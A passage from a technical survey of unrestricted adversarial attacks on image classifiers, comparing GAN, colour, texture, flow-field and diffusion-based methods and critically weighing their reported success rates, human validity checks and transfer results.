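Five people judged each image, and the majority decided. For each classifier and group of layers, the judges saw about 192 unaltered BigGAN images that the classifier had assigned to the requested class, and rejected about 53 of them. So even before the attack, over a quarter of the images did not show the requested class clearly enough for most judges.

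The attack continued with the images that the judges had accepted. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) report that around 80% of the altered images kept their class. If the rejected originals also count as failures, the figure is about 58%. The 80% may be too high, because judges saw the altered image beside the original, which could help them recognise it, and only those who had accepted the original voted on the altered version. The result is still much better evidence for ImageNet than the 2019 experiment provided.

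The 2020 experiments also compared ordinary classifiers with two trained against small pixel changes. The table gives the average size of the change needed to make each classifier output the chosen wrong label. A larger number means a more robust classifier, but numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
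| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 changes | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training helped against fine changes but made the classifiers about three times easier to fool with coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained classifiers learn to ignore fine texture and so depend more on large features, some of which are unreliable. These classifiers' lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images may also contribute, at 55% to 58% compared with 76% for the standard ResNet-50. On MNIST, adversarial training did not affect how easily coarse changes fooled the classifiers, perhaps because coarse and fine features are hard to separate in small digits. Testing a defence only on MNIST can therefore miss harm that it does on ImageNet.

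### Altering StyleGAN's style and noise

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for large and small features. As *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains, StyleGAN starts every image from the same learned constant. An eight-layer network converts the latent code into an intermediate code, which sets "style" values at each layer of the generator. Each layer also receives random noise, which determines small details. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the earliest style values control the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the last ones the colours and materials.

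The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the style values *y*, the noise η or both. For an untargeted attack, each step on the style values is

$$y^{(t+1)} = y^{(t)} - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{y}\, J(F(g(y^{(t)}, \eta^{(t)})),\, c_{\min})\big)$$

where *g* is the generator, *F* is the classifier, and *J* is the classifier's loss for *c*_min, the label it considered least likely. The search stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer. With ε at 0.004, ten steps can move a style value by at most 0.04. No term in the loss protects the original class, so the attack relies on these small movements to preserve it. Style changes took about seven steps on average and noise changes about four.

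Tests on CelebA-HQ, a set of 1,024 × 1,024 celebrity faces, involve high-resolution images but little other difficulty, since the task was to tell men from women. LSUN is more varied, with ten kinds of scene as well as cars and cats. For the cars and cats, the attacks targeted an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 possible labels, but people only had to recognise a car or a cat. None of these tests required one generator to produce images of 1,000 classes, or people to tell similar classes apart.

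On LSUN, the majority of three workers identified the correct class in 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. Workers took 70.8% and 74.3% of them, respectively, for real photographs, compared with 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images, so the attack reduced realism only slightly. These results show that an attack can work on detailed, fairly varied images when the generator is good and the classes are easy to recognise.

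The faces had no human labels, though their validity is more doubtful. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that the attack sometimes made women's faces more masculine or removed men's beards. Such an image may fool a gender classifier partly because the attack changed a feature that people would use to judge gender.

### Training classifiers on generated images

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on equal numbers of ordinary images and attack images that had fooled the classifier within ten steps. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 88.9% to 89.5% for LSUN and from 95.7% to 96.2% for CelebA-HQ. Accuracy on attack images rose from zero to 78.4% for LSUN and 83.6% for CelebA-HQ. The gains on ordinary images are small, and Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs.

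Dunn and colleagues' 2019 result seems to contradict this, because their generator could still adapt to fool an MNIST classifier after 30 rounds of such training. The generator had 5,000 steps to adapt in each round, and in the early rounds the share of images that fooled the classifier rose above 80%.

The main difference is whether the attacker could respond to the defence. Poursaeed and colleagues kept StyleGAN's weights fixed and don't say whether they ran the attack again on the finished classifier. The original classifier scored zero because they searched for images until it failed. An unlimited new search might bring the retrained classifier close to zero too. Its score of 78.4% shows that it learned to handle this kind of image, but a retrained generator might still find other kinds.

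If realistic adversarial examples are generalisation errors, as Stutz and colleagues argue, correcting some of them should also improve accuracy on new photographs, even though many errors can remain for an attacker to find. The benefit depends on the generator. In their experiments, the link between such examples and test error was weaker on pictures of clothing, because the generated examples were not close enough to the classifier's real errors.

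By contrast, Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on images from Song and colleagues' latent search lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They attribute the drop to lower image quality, but wrong labels are another likely cause. Workers didn't see the intended class in about 9% to 16% of the images from Song and colleagues' tests against adversarially trained classifiers, compared with about 1% of the StyleGAN images on LSUN.

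*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019) proposes a related method that combines the label-related part of one image's StyleGAN code with the rest of another's. It depends on knowing which parts of the code affect the label. In their follow-up paper, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues criticise this method for using only fine changes and maintain that coarse style changes don't alter labels such as gender. The altered faces in their own 2019 paper give reason to doubt this.

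The follow-up also tested the LSUN classifier on attacks it had not trained against, including pixel changes, recolouring and small spatial distortions. Its accuracy averaged 42.1%, compared with 36.5% for the best rival, which had trained on changes limited by a measure of visual similarity. The rival's average includes the StyleGAN attack, on which it did badly, but the 42.1% does not. On the three attacks new to both classifiers, the follow-up's classifier averaged 46.5% and the rival 43.0%. The gap is much larger on ordinary images, where they scored 89.5% and 72.4%.

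### GAN attacks since 2020

Researchers have increasingly used these methods to test classifiers rather than attack them. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues presented their activation method as a way to find software faults. They deliberately made classifiers rely on irrelevant features, such as whether the sky was cloudy when telling castles from palaces, and report that their method detected such faults where pixel-based tests missed them. They also state that BigGAN consistently produces images of the requested class, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which the judges rejected over a quarter of its images.

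Their activation method was one of the five test generators that Riccio and Tonella compared in 2022. In Maryam and colleagues' comparison, diffusion models had overtaken GANs on varied photographs by the end of 2024. GANs are harder to train and can suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator learns only some of the variety in its training images. An attack that uses such a generator will miss classifier errors on the kinds of image the generator leaves out.

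## Altering real photographs instead of generating new ones

An attacker who starts from a labelled photograph doesn't need a generator that covers ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The photograph already shows a realistic member of its class, so the attacker only has to change how the classifier labels it without changing how a person would. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, argued for this approach because GAN-based attacks usually couldn't scale to ImageNet. They slightly overstated the problem, since Dunn and colleagues ran their BigGAN attack on ImageNet the same year, though the images were poor.

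Altering a photograph gives the attacker less freedom than generating one, because the edited image keeps the original object, pose and layout. This approach can't produce Song and colleagues' newly designed stop sign, for example. The original label is also less certain to remain correct than in a norm-bounded attack, so a large edit needs some other restriction to preserve the class. Attacks that move pixels keep the movement smooth, colour attacks keep the colours plausible, and texture attacks stop early. Many later attacks edit photographs with a diffusion model.

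### Moving pixels with a flow field

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, but people see the same picture. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, built an attack called stAdv on this observation. A flow field gives each pixel *i* of the new image a displacement $(\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$, which points to the place in the original where the pixel gets its value:

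$$(u_i, v_i) = (u_i^{\text{adv}} + \Delta u_i,\; v_i^{\text{adv}} + \Delta v_i)$$

This place usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones:

$$x_i^{\text{adv}} = \sum_{q \in N(u_i, v_i)} x_q\,(1 - |u_i - u_q|)(1 - |v_i - v_q|)$$

If a pixel takes its value from 0.3 pixels to the right, for example, the result is 70% of the original pixel and 30% of its right-hand neighbour. The average varies smoothly with the displacement, so the attacker can use gradients to find a flow field *f* that minimises

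$$\max\Big\{\max_{c \ne t} g_c(x^{\text{adv}}) - g_t(x^{\text{adv}}),\ 0\Big\} + \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

where $g_c$ is the classifier's score for class *c* and *t* is the label the attacker wants. The first term reaches zero when *t* draws level with the best of the other classes. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, moving every pixel the same way costs nothing, while abrupt changes of direction cost a lot.

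In white-box tests without a human check of validity, stAdv fooled MNIST classifiers at least 99.95% of the time and CIFAR-10 classifiers at least 98.8% of the time. Bhattad and colleagues later ran it against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fooled it every time. The altered images rarely transferred, with rates of 5% and 9% between ResNet-50 and two other classifiers.

Xiao and colleagues also tested realism on 600 pictures from an ImageNet-compatible set. Workers saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered version 47.0% of the time (±2.0 points). They would choose a perfect fake 50% of the time, so the altered pictures were only slightly easier to detect. The researchers didn't ask workers what the pictures showed.

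stAdv moved the pixels in these pictures very little. Xiao and colleagues give the typical displacement as 0.000211 for 299 × 299 pictures and 0.0518 for MNIST, without stating a unit. If these are fractions of the image's width, a typical pixel moved about 0.06 pixels on the photographs and 1.5 pixels on the digits. A shift of 0.06 pixels changes a pixel's value by about 6% of the difference between neighbouring pixels, or about 15/255 at a boundary between black and white. On large photographs, stAdv may therefore be close to an ordinary small change in pixel values, concentrated along edges.

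Later versions apply the flow field to only part of an image. *SSTA* (2023) moves only the pixels inside a masked region, and *STBA* moves only the fine detail.

### Changing colours

The simplest colour attack shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture by random amounts until the classifier assigns it a different label. The results often look unnatural, so later attacks restrict which colours can change and how.

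Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, required one function *f* to recolour every pixel. Two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, which helps preserve outlines and shading. Their attack, ReColorAdv, sets the value of *f* on a grid of colours and interpolates between them. It minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_j \sum_{k \in N(j)} \big\| (f(c_j) - c_j) - (f(c_k) - c_k) \big\|_2$$

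where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss for fooling the classifier, $c_j$ is a colour on the grid and *N(j)* contains its neighbours. The second term resembles the flow-field penalty but applies to movement between colours, so that similar colours change in similar ways. The attack also limits how far any colour can move. In the ordinary red, green and blue colour space, the limit is about 25/255 per channel, so that version is a norm-bounded attack with a large limit and an extra restriction. Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look, because the ordinary space left bright green patches.

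ReColorAdv reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%, but it reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on small pixel changes only from 84.8% to 50.6%.

Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, gave different objects different rules. A segmentation network divides the photograph into regions, and the attack adds a random colour shift to each:

$$x'_k = x_k + \frac{n}{N}\,(0,\ N_k^a,\ N_k^b)$$

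Here $x_k$ contains the colours of region *k* in a colour space that separates lightness from colour, *n* is the current trial number and *N* the maximum number of trials. The zero leaves lightness unchanged. $N_k^a$ shifts colours between green and red, and $N_k^b$ between blue and yellow. People's colours stay the same, plants stay between green and yellow, and water and sky stay between green and blue. Everything else, such as a wall or curtain, can take any colour. The shifts grow with each trial until the classifier changes its answer, so the attacker needs only the predicted label.

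On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, ColorFool changed ResNet-50's prediction 91.7% of the time. This figure includes changes to predictions that were already wrong, as 27% were. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues didn't have people judge the results. They used NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality, and ColorFool's images scored 5.24, compared with 5.23 for the originals. But a version without the colour rules also scored 5.24, although they describe its colours as unrealistic, so the score evidently doesn't reflect unnatural colours.

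Colour can also help define a class. ImageNet has a class for the Granny Smith, a green apple, and ColorFool's rules seem to allow turning one red. The later *Natural Color Fool* (2022) replaces ColorFool's hand-picked categories with a library of colour distributions and refines the result using a surrogate classifier's gradients.

Bhattad and colleagues used a network that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs. Their attack, cAdv, gives this network *C* the photograph's lightness $X_L$, a few colour hints $X_{ab}$ and a mask *M* that marks where the hints apply. It then adjusts the hints and the mask:

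$$(M^*, X_{ab}^*) = \arg\min_{M,\, X_{ab}} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\big)$$

where *F* is the target classifier and *J* is low when *F* confidently outputs *t*. The network's own uncertainty shows which colours are safe to change. It is confident that a road is grey but not about the colour of an umbrella, so the attack starts with 50 true colours from the parts where the network is most confident. When Bhattad and colleagues instead changed the network's weights and gave it no hints, the colours became unrealistic. In one such image, the road under a car turned blue and the classifier labelled the picture a tench, a kind of fish.

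### Transferring texture

Bhattad and colleagues' other attack, tAdv, gives a photograph some of the texture of an image from the target class. It measures texture with VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, whose layers each contain many feature maps. Each map records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position. The attack computes

$$G_{ij}^{m,n}(I) = \sum_p f_{i,p}^m(I)\; U\!f_{j,p}^n(I)$$

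where $f_{i,p}^m$ is the strength of pattern *i* at position *p* in layer *m*, and *U* enlarges the maps of layer *n* to match. The sum over positions records which patterns occur together but not where, so it describes texture without layout. The attack changes the pixels of the photograph $I_v$ to minimise

$$\alpha \sum_{(m,n)} \frac{1}{C^2} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v) - G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_t)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G_{ij}^{m,n}(I_v)\big)} + \beta J(F(I_v), t)$$

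where $I_t$ supplies the texture and *C* is the number of feature maps in layer *n*. Nothing in this loss keeps the object recognisable. The attack relies on running for only 14 steps and choosing a texture image from the target class that already resembles the photograph.

The table compares ImageNet results for attacks on ResNet-50. Bhattad and colleagues used ten clearly different classes and aimed for a chosen label, while any change of label counted as a success for ColorFool. None of the success or transfer rates includes a human check of validity.

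| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 | Transfer between classifiers | People preferred the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 100% | 5% to 9% | 47% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 35% and 59% | No study |
| cAdv | 99.8% | 18% to 31% | 47% |
| tAdv | 98% to 99% | 20% to 35% | 43% |

ColorFool's 59% was for AlexNet, a much weaker classifier. Images made against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 11% of the time.

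cAdv's realism result is striking because the largest change to a pixel value in each image averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 14 times the common limit of 8/255. When Bhattad and colleagues let an ordinary pixel attack change values by up to 0.35, workers preferred its images only 33% of the time. But their study seems to have made altered images harder to detect than Xiao and colleagues' study did. They formed 600 pairs from 200 altered images and their 200 originals, so many pairs must have shown two different photographs. Workers also tended to prefer some classes, such as merganser ducks over photocopiers, regardless of the attack.

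### Photographs that need no editing

An attacker can also search for unaltered photographs that the classifier already gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced the ImageNet-A dataset. They collected photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and removed those that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, leaving 7,500. These photographs still count as unrestricted adversarial examples.

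DenseNet-121, a different classifier from the one used to select the photographs, got only about 2% of ImageNet-A right in 2019, so the errors transferred far better than those of most attacks. Its accuracy would be higher on ordinary photographs, because the selection removed the easy ones. OpenAI's CLIP scored 77% on ImageNet-A in 2021, and Google's CoCa scored 90% in 2022. Both models had learned from much larger collections of images and captions, and they avoided most of these errors without training against any attack.

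### The 2021 competition

Contestants in a 2021 competition at CVPR, a computer vision conference, had to alter ImageNet photographs in any way they liked so that hidden classifiers would misclassify them. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that the organisers scored similarity to the original photograph mainly to stop contestants from submitting pictures found online.

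The contest had three stages with 5,000 photographs each. In the first two, software calculated the score:

$$S = 100 \times S_{\text{ASR}} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\text{FID}, 200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2(d - 0.2)}$$

$S_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of images that fooled the classifiers. FID compares the statistics of the altered and original sets, and *d* is the LPIPS distance between each altered image and its original, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. A distance of up to 0.2 does not reduce the score, 0.45 reduces it by 29%, and 0.7 or more reduces it to zero. The contest therefore limited distance from an existing image, though with LPIPS instead of a pixel norm.

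The finalists submitted their programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 private photographs. Five people compared each altered image with its original, and the final score was

$$S_{\text{final}} = \sum_{\hat{x}\,:\,F(\hat{x}) \ne y} S_s(\hat{x}) \times \frac{S_q(\hat{x})}{5}$$

The sum covers only images that fooled the classifier. $S_s$ is 1 if most judges thought the image's meaning had not changed and 0 otherwise, so this score includes validity. $S_q$ is the average quality rating from 1 to 5. The organisers' report describes level 1 as the best quality. That would give worse images higher scores, so the judges presumably used the reverse order. A perfect entry would score 5,000.

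*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes the winning method and gives the number of teams as 1,559. Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams, so the figure of 1,559 probably includes teams that registered but never submitted.

### The winning method

The winners started from a pixel attack called DTMI-FGSM, which combines several known ways of improving transfer. Each step is

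$$m_{s+1} = \gamma m_s + \frac{W * \nabla L(f(T(x_s)), y)}{\|W * \nabla L(f(T(x_s)), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{s+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_s + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{s+1})\big)$$

where *f* is now a group of surrogate classifiers and *L* is their loss for the correct label *y*. *T* randomly resizes and pads the image, *W* blurs the gradient, and *m* carries over part of the previous steps' direction. These changes discourage the attack from exploiting quirks of the surrogates. $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips every pixel value to within ε of the original.

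Attackers usually choose one ε for all photographs. Liu and colleagues reasoned that some photographs lie closer than others to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes, so each needs a different ε. The attacker can't measure the distance to a hidden classifier's boundary, so their geometry-aware method, GA-DTMI-FGSM, estimates it with a separate group of validation classifiers. It runs the attack with a small ε and checks the validation group's confidence in the correct class. If that confidence is at or above a threshold, the attack continues from the current image with a larger ε. The attack doesn't use the validation group's gradients, so fooling this group is a better sign that the image will fool an unseen classifier than fooling the classifiers whose gradients it does use.

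In the contest, the threshold was 1%, the possible limits were 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255, and each group contained eight classifiers. In a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the method fooled an unseen classifier 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for DTMI-FGSM with a fixed limit, and made smaller changes. However, Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for that test by querying the same classifier.

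### Why the winners made small changes

The table lists the five best entries. The first two percentages, the last two quality scores and the third team's pixel limit are calculated from published figures. An image whose meaning changed gets a quality score of zero.

| Team | Final score | Fooled the hidden classifier | Average quality out of 5 | Largest pixel change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
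| AdvRandom | 2,210 | 78% | 2.85 | 4 to 64, chosen for each image |
| GoodAdv | 2,114 | 92% | 2.3 | No fixed limit |
| DemiguiseWoo | 1,861 | Not reported | Not reported | About 17 |
| Advers | 1,816 | 95% | 1.9 | 32 |
| fangzheng00 | 1,805 | 78% | 2.3 | 16 |

Four of the five entries changed pixel values directly, within a set limit. One of these, DemiguiseWoo, also penalised LPIPS distance, and its 50 small steps could change a pixel value by at most about 17. The fifth entry, GoodAdv, rescaled the frequencies that make up a photograph and concentrated its changes in fine detail, where people notice them less. No entry recoloured objects, transferred textures or used a generator. However, most of the limits were well above the usual 8/255, and the quality scores suggest that the changes were often visible.

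The scoring largely explains these choices. Both scores rewarded resemblance to the original, so a heavily edited image could lose points even if people immediately recognised what it showed. Advers tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and chose pixel changes because they got a higher machine score. AdvRandom won because its images looked better, although it fooled the hidden classifier less often than GoodAdv or Advers. The result shows which attacks suit a contest that rewards resemblance, but not that small changes are the best way to fool a classifier while keeping the image's class.

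Poor transfer was another reason to avoid colour attacks. When Liu and colleagues ran ReColorAdv on ImageNet, it fooled the surrogates 89.7% of the time but an unseen classifier only 9.1% of the time. An unrestricted version of their own method, which changes colour and texture by adjusting the statistics of a network's internal features, fooled the same classifier 58.3% of the time. It also reduced one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 66.9% to 28.5%, while the winning pixel method reduced it only to 64.7%. The pixel method did slightly better against EfficientNet-L2, a design the organisers used in the second stage, reducing accuracy from 99.5% to 81.3%, compared with 86.0% for the unrestricted version. Liu and colleagues don't report human labels for either set of images.

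## Steering diffusion models towards misclassified images

A diffusion model can generate a new image from random noise or modify an existing photograph, and attackers use both abilities. A guided attack steers the image towards a wrong label while the model is generating it. A latent attack converts a photograph into noise, adjusts the noise and converts it back into an image.

Both kinds can use a public model, such as OpenAI's ImageNet diffusion model or Stable Diffusion, so the attacker doesn't have to train a generator on a large dataset. The diffusion model's weights stay the same or nearly the same, and attacking another classifier requires only that classifier's gradients. Dunn and colleagues, by contrast, had to retrain BigGAN for each target.

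### From an image to noise and back

A diffusion model learns from images that a program has deliberately made noisy. After step *t* of *T*, a training image $x_0$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise with standard deviation 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy image, the step number and usually a class label or caption *y*. Its prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$ also gives an estimate of the clean image:

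$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise $x_T$, estimates the clean image, moves to a slightly less noisy $x_{T-1}$ and repeats. The original method adds a little fresh noise at every step. A faster method called DDIM can do without it:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$$

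The starting noise then determines the whole picture, so $x_T$ works like a GAN's latent code.

DDIM inversion runs these steps backwards to find the noise that would produce a given photograph. Going from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ exactly would require the network's prediction for $x_t$, which isn't available yet, so the program uses the prediction for $x_{t-1}$ instead. The errors from this approximation add up, and the recovered picture differs slightly from the photograph, except in invertible methods such as *IDATA*. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion add another error because they work on a compressed version of the image, from which a decoder has to rebuild the pixels.

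### Setting the classifier against the generator

Guided attacks adapt a technique called classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021 to make a diffusion model draw a chosen class *c*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

The first term comes from the diffusion model and points towards more natural images. The second comes from a classifier and points towards images that it assigns to *c*. An attacker gives the diffusion model the class *y* that people should see, but takes the target classifier's gradient for a wrong label $y_a$.

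Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add this gradient after each denoising step:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

where $p_f$ is the target classifier's confidence, *s* sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. The factor $\sigma_t^2$ comes from a short derivation. Near the mean μ of the next image's distribution, the classifier's log-confidence is roughly linear with some gradient *g*. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{(x-\mu)\cdot g}$ gives another normal density with its mean at $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$.

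After generating an image, the attack also uses the gradient at that image to adjust the starting noise, then generates a new image from it. On ImageNet, it ran five such rounds of 200 denoising steps each.

The update resembles the latent search on digits, but uses the diffusion model's class label instead of the auxiliary classifier. Dai and colleagues argue that many small pushes, each followed by denoising, distort an image less than changing a GAN's short, sensitive code. Their derivation justifies the form of the update, but it doesn't prove that people will still see class *y*.

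AdvDiff fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.8% of its ImageNet attempts. FID rose from 12.3 for the diffusion model's ordinary images to 16.2 for AdvDiff's, and the Inception Score fell from 385.5 to 343.8. When Dai and colleagues ran the latent search with BigGAN, it succeeded 96.8% of the time, but the Inception Score fell from 250.3 to 129.4. They attribute such drops partly to images that also fool the Inception network used to compute the score.

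Dai and colleagues checked validity only on MNIST, where they asked 20 people to look for digits that had changed class. The participants flagged 10% of AdvDiff's digits and 43% of the GAN search's. The 43% is about three to four times the share that workers rejected in Song and colleagues' own study, so the rerun may not show the GAN search at its best. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues observe that AdvDiff tends to combine features of the intended and target classes, which makes the true label less certain.

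### Giving the classifier a clean image

A classifier trained on clean photographs performs poorly on half-noisy ones, so its gradient is of little use in the early steps. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) instead give the classifier $\hat{x}_0$, an estimate of the final image. Strictly, the attack should average the classifier's output over every final image that $x_t$ could lead to, but that would take a lot of compute, so they use the single estimate.

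Their method, ScoreAG, can draw pictures from scratch or alter a photograph $x^*$. To alter one, it follows the direction

$$\nabla \log p_y(x_t) \;-\; \frac{s_x}{2}\,\nabla \|x^* - \hat{x}_0\|^2 \;+\; s_y\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid \hat{x}_0)$$

The first term keeps the picture typical of class *y*, the second keeps it close to the photograph, and the third fools the classifier. The weights $s_x$ and $s_y$ control the balance. ScoreAG sets no strict limit on the distance from the photograph. In one example, it removed a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark, and the classifier's prediction changed to hammerhead. The largest change to a pixel value was 188/255, yet the picture still showed a tiger shark.

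### AdvDiffuser and the most robust classifiers

Chen, Gao and colleagues made the strongest claim for guided attacks in *AdvDiffuser* (2023), reporting success rates close to 100% against the top classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models. After each denoising step, their attack runs PGD on the partly denoised image to raise the classifier's loss for the correct class.

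If the attacker starts from a photograph, a saliency map *m* marks the regions that matter most to the classifier's correct answer. The program then blends in the original:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot \hat{x}_{t-1}$$

where $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ is the attacked picture and $x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with a matching amount of noise. The object therefore changes little, while the attack has more freedom in the background.

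AdvDiffuser limits how much PGD can change the current picture at each step, but not the total change from the original photograph. The limit at each step is a small ℓ2 distance, always less than the diffusion model's own noise. In practice the results stay close to the original, probably because AdvDiffuser repeats the blend at all 400 steps, so even a low value of *m* has a large cumulative effect.

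Chen and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with full access to each classifier. It reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained classifiers to between 0.2% and 0.6%, compared with 29% to 38% under pixel changes of up to 4/255. The altered photographs had LPIPS distances of about 0.05 from the originals and FIDs of 26 to 27. The pixel version of the method that won the 2021 competition left accuracies of 1.0% to 5.6%, with LPIPS distances of 0.24 to 0.34.

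These accuracies overstate the attack's success because they include photographs that the classifier already got wrong before the attack. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers typically mislabel a third or more of ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues also report no human labels for the altered images.

The near-100% claim doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the three most robust classifiers kept 9.8% to 11.8% accuracy. The paper labels these figures as success rates, but they make sense only as remaining accuracy, since an undefended classifier scores zero under a standard attack in the same table.

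Chen and colleagues report a 99.1% success rate for AdvDiffuser on faces generated from scratch, compared with 91.1% for Song and colleagues' GAN attack. The comparison doesn't show which attack succeeds more often, because 91.1% is Song and colleagues' validity figure, and Chen and colleagues don't mention a human check for theirs.

Chen and colleagues also used AdvDiffuser's images to train CIFAR-10 classifiers. Under an attack limited by perceptual distance, one of these got 35.6% of images right, while a classifier trained on ℓ2 changes got 0%. But the ℓ2-trained classifier was more accurate under pixel changes of up to 8/255 (33.4% compared with 8.0%) and on ordinary images (90.2% compared with 81.8%).

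### Combining guidance with a saliency map

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines AdvDiff's update with a blend like AdvDiffuser's, but builds the saliency map without gradients. For each internal feature map, it masks out everything in the photograph except the parts the map highlights, runs the classifier on the result, and weights the map by the score for the correct class. Replacing this saliency map with AdvDiffuser's gradient-based one lowered the success rate against ResNet-50 from 97.6% to 92.6% and worsened FID from 44.9 to 56.8.

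On 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50, VGG19, Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-B 89% to 100% of the time when it had full access to the classifier. Images made against one of these four fooled nine other classifiers 50% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 44% to 50% for AdvDiff. None of these rates includes a human check.

For face recognition, Huang and Tang compute the gradient on the estimated clean image, as ScoreAG does, because recognition models are trained on clean images. The same reasoning applies to ImageNet classifiers, but for those, Huang and Tang use the noisy image.

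### Changing the latent code of a real photograph

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced DiffAttack, which inverts a photograph into a latent, changes the latent and denoises it. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the attack finds the change by backpropagating a classifier's loss through the denoising steps.

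DiffAttack also uses two kinds of attention map inside the diffusion model. Cross-attention maps link each part of the picture to words in the caption. The attack disrupts these links, treating the diffusion model as an extra classifier, in the hope that an image that fools it will also fool unseen classifiers. Self-attention maps record how parts of the picture relate to each other, and the attack keeps them nearly constant to preserve the layout.

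ACA, another attack from 2023, adjusts the fully noised code $z_T$. It saves memory by approximating the gradient instead of computing it through every denoising step. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that an unchanged $z_T$ nearly reproduces the photograph, but adding a little noise to it can make the result look quite different, especially if the noise is adversarial.

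They also found that a single loss for both similarity and fooling forces a trade-off. When they gave similarity more weight, the success rate fell and SSIM rose. (SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and equals 1 for identical pictures.)

Their own attack, APA, handles the two aims in separate stages. In the first, it trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, on the one photograph, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The model then tends to reproduce that photograph even from a disturbed code. In the second stage, the attack inverts the photograph and takes ten steps of the form

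$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{g}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad z_T \leftarrow z_T + 0.04 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m)$$

where *g* is the gradient of a surrogate classifier's loss and *m* accumulates the gradients from earlier steps. Each number in the code can move by at most 0.4, while random starting noise has a standard deviation of 1. This limits the change to the code but not to the pixels.

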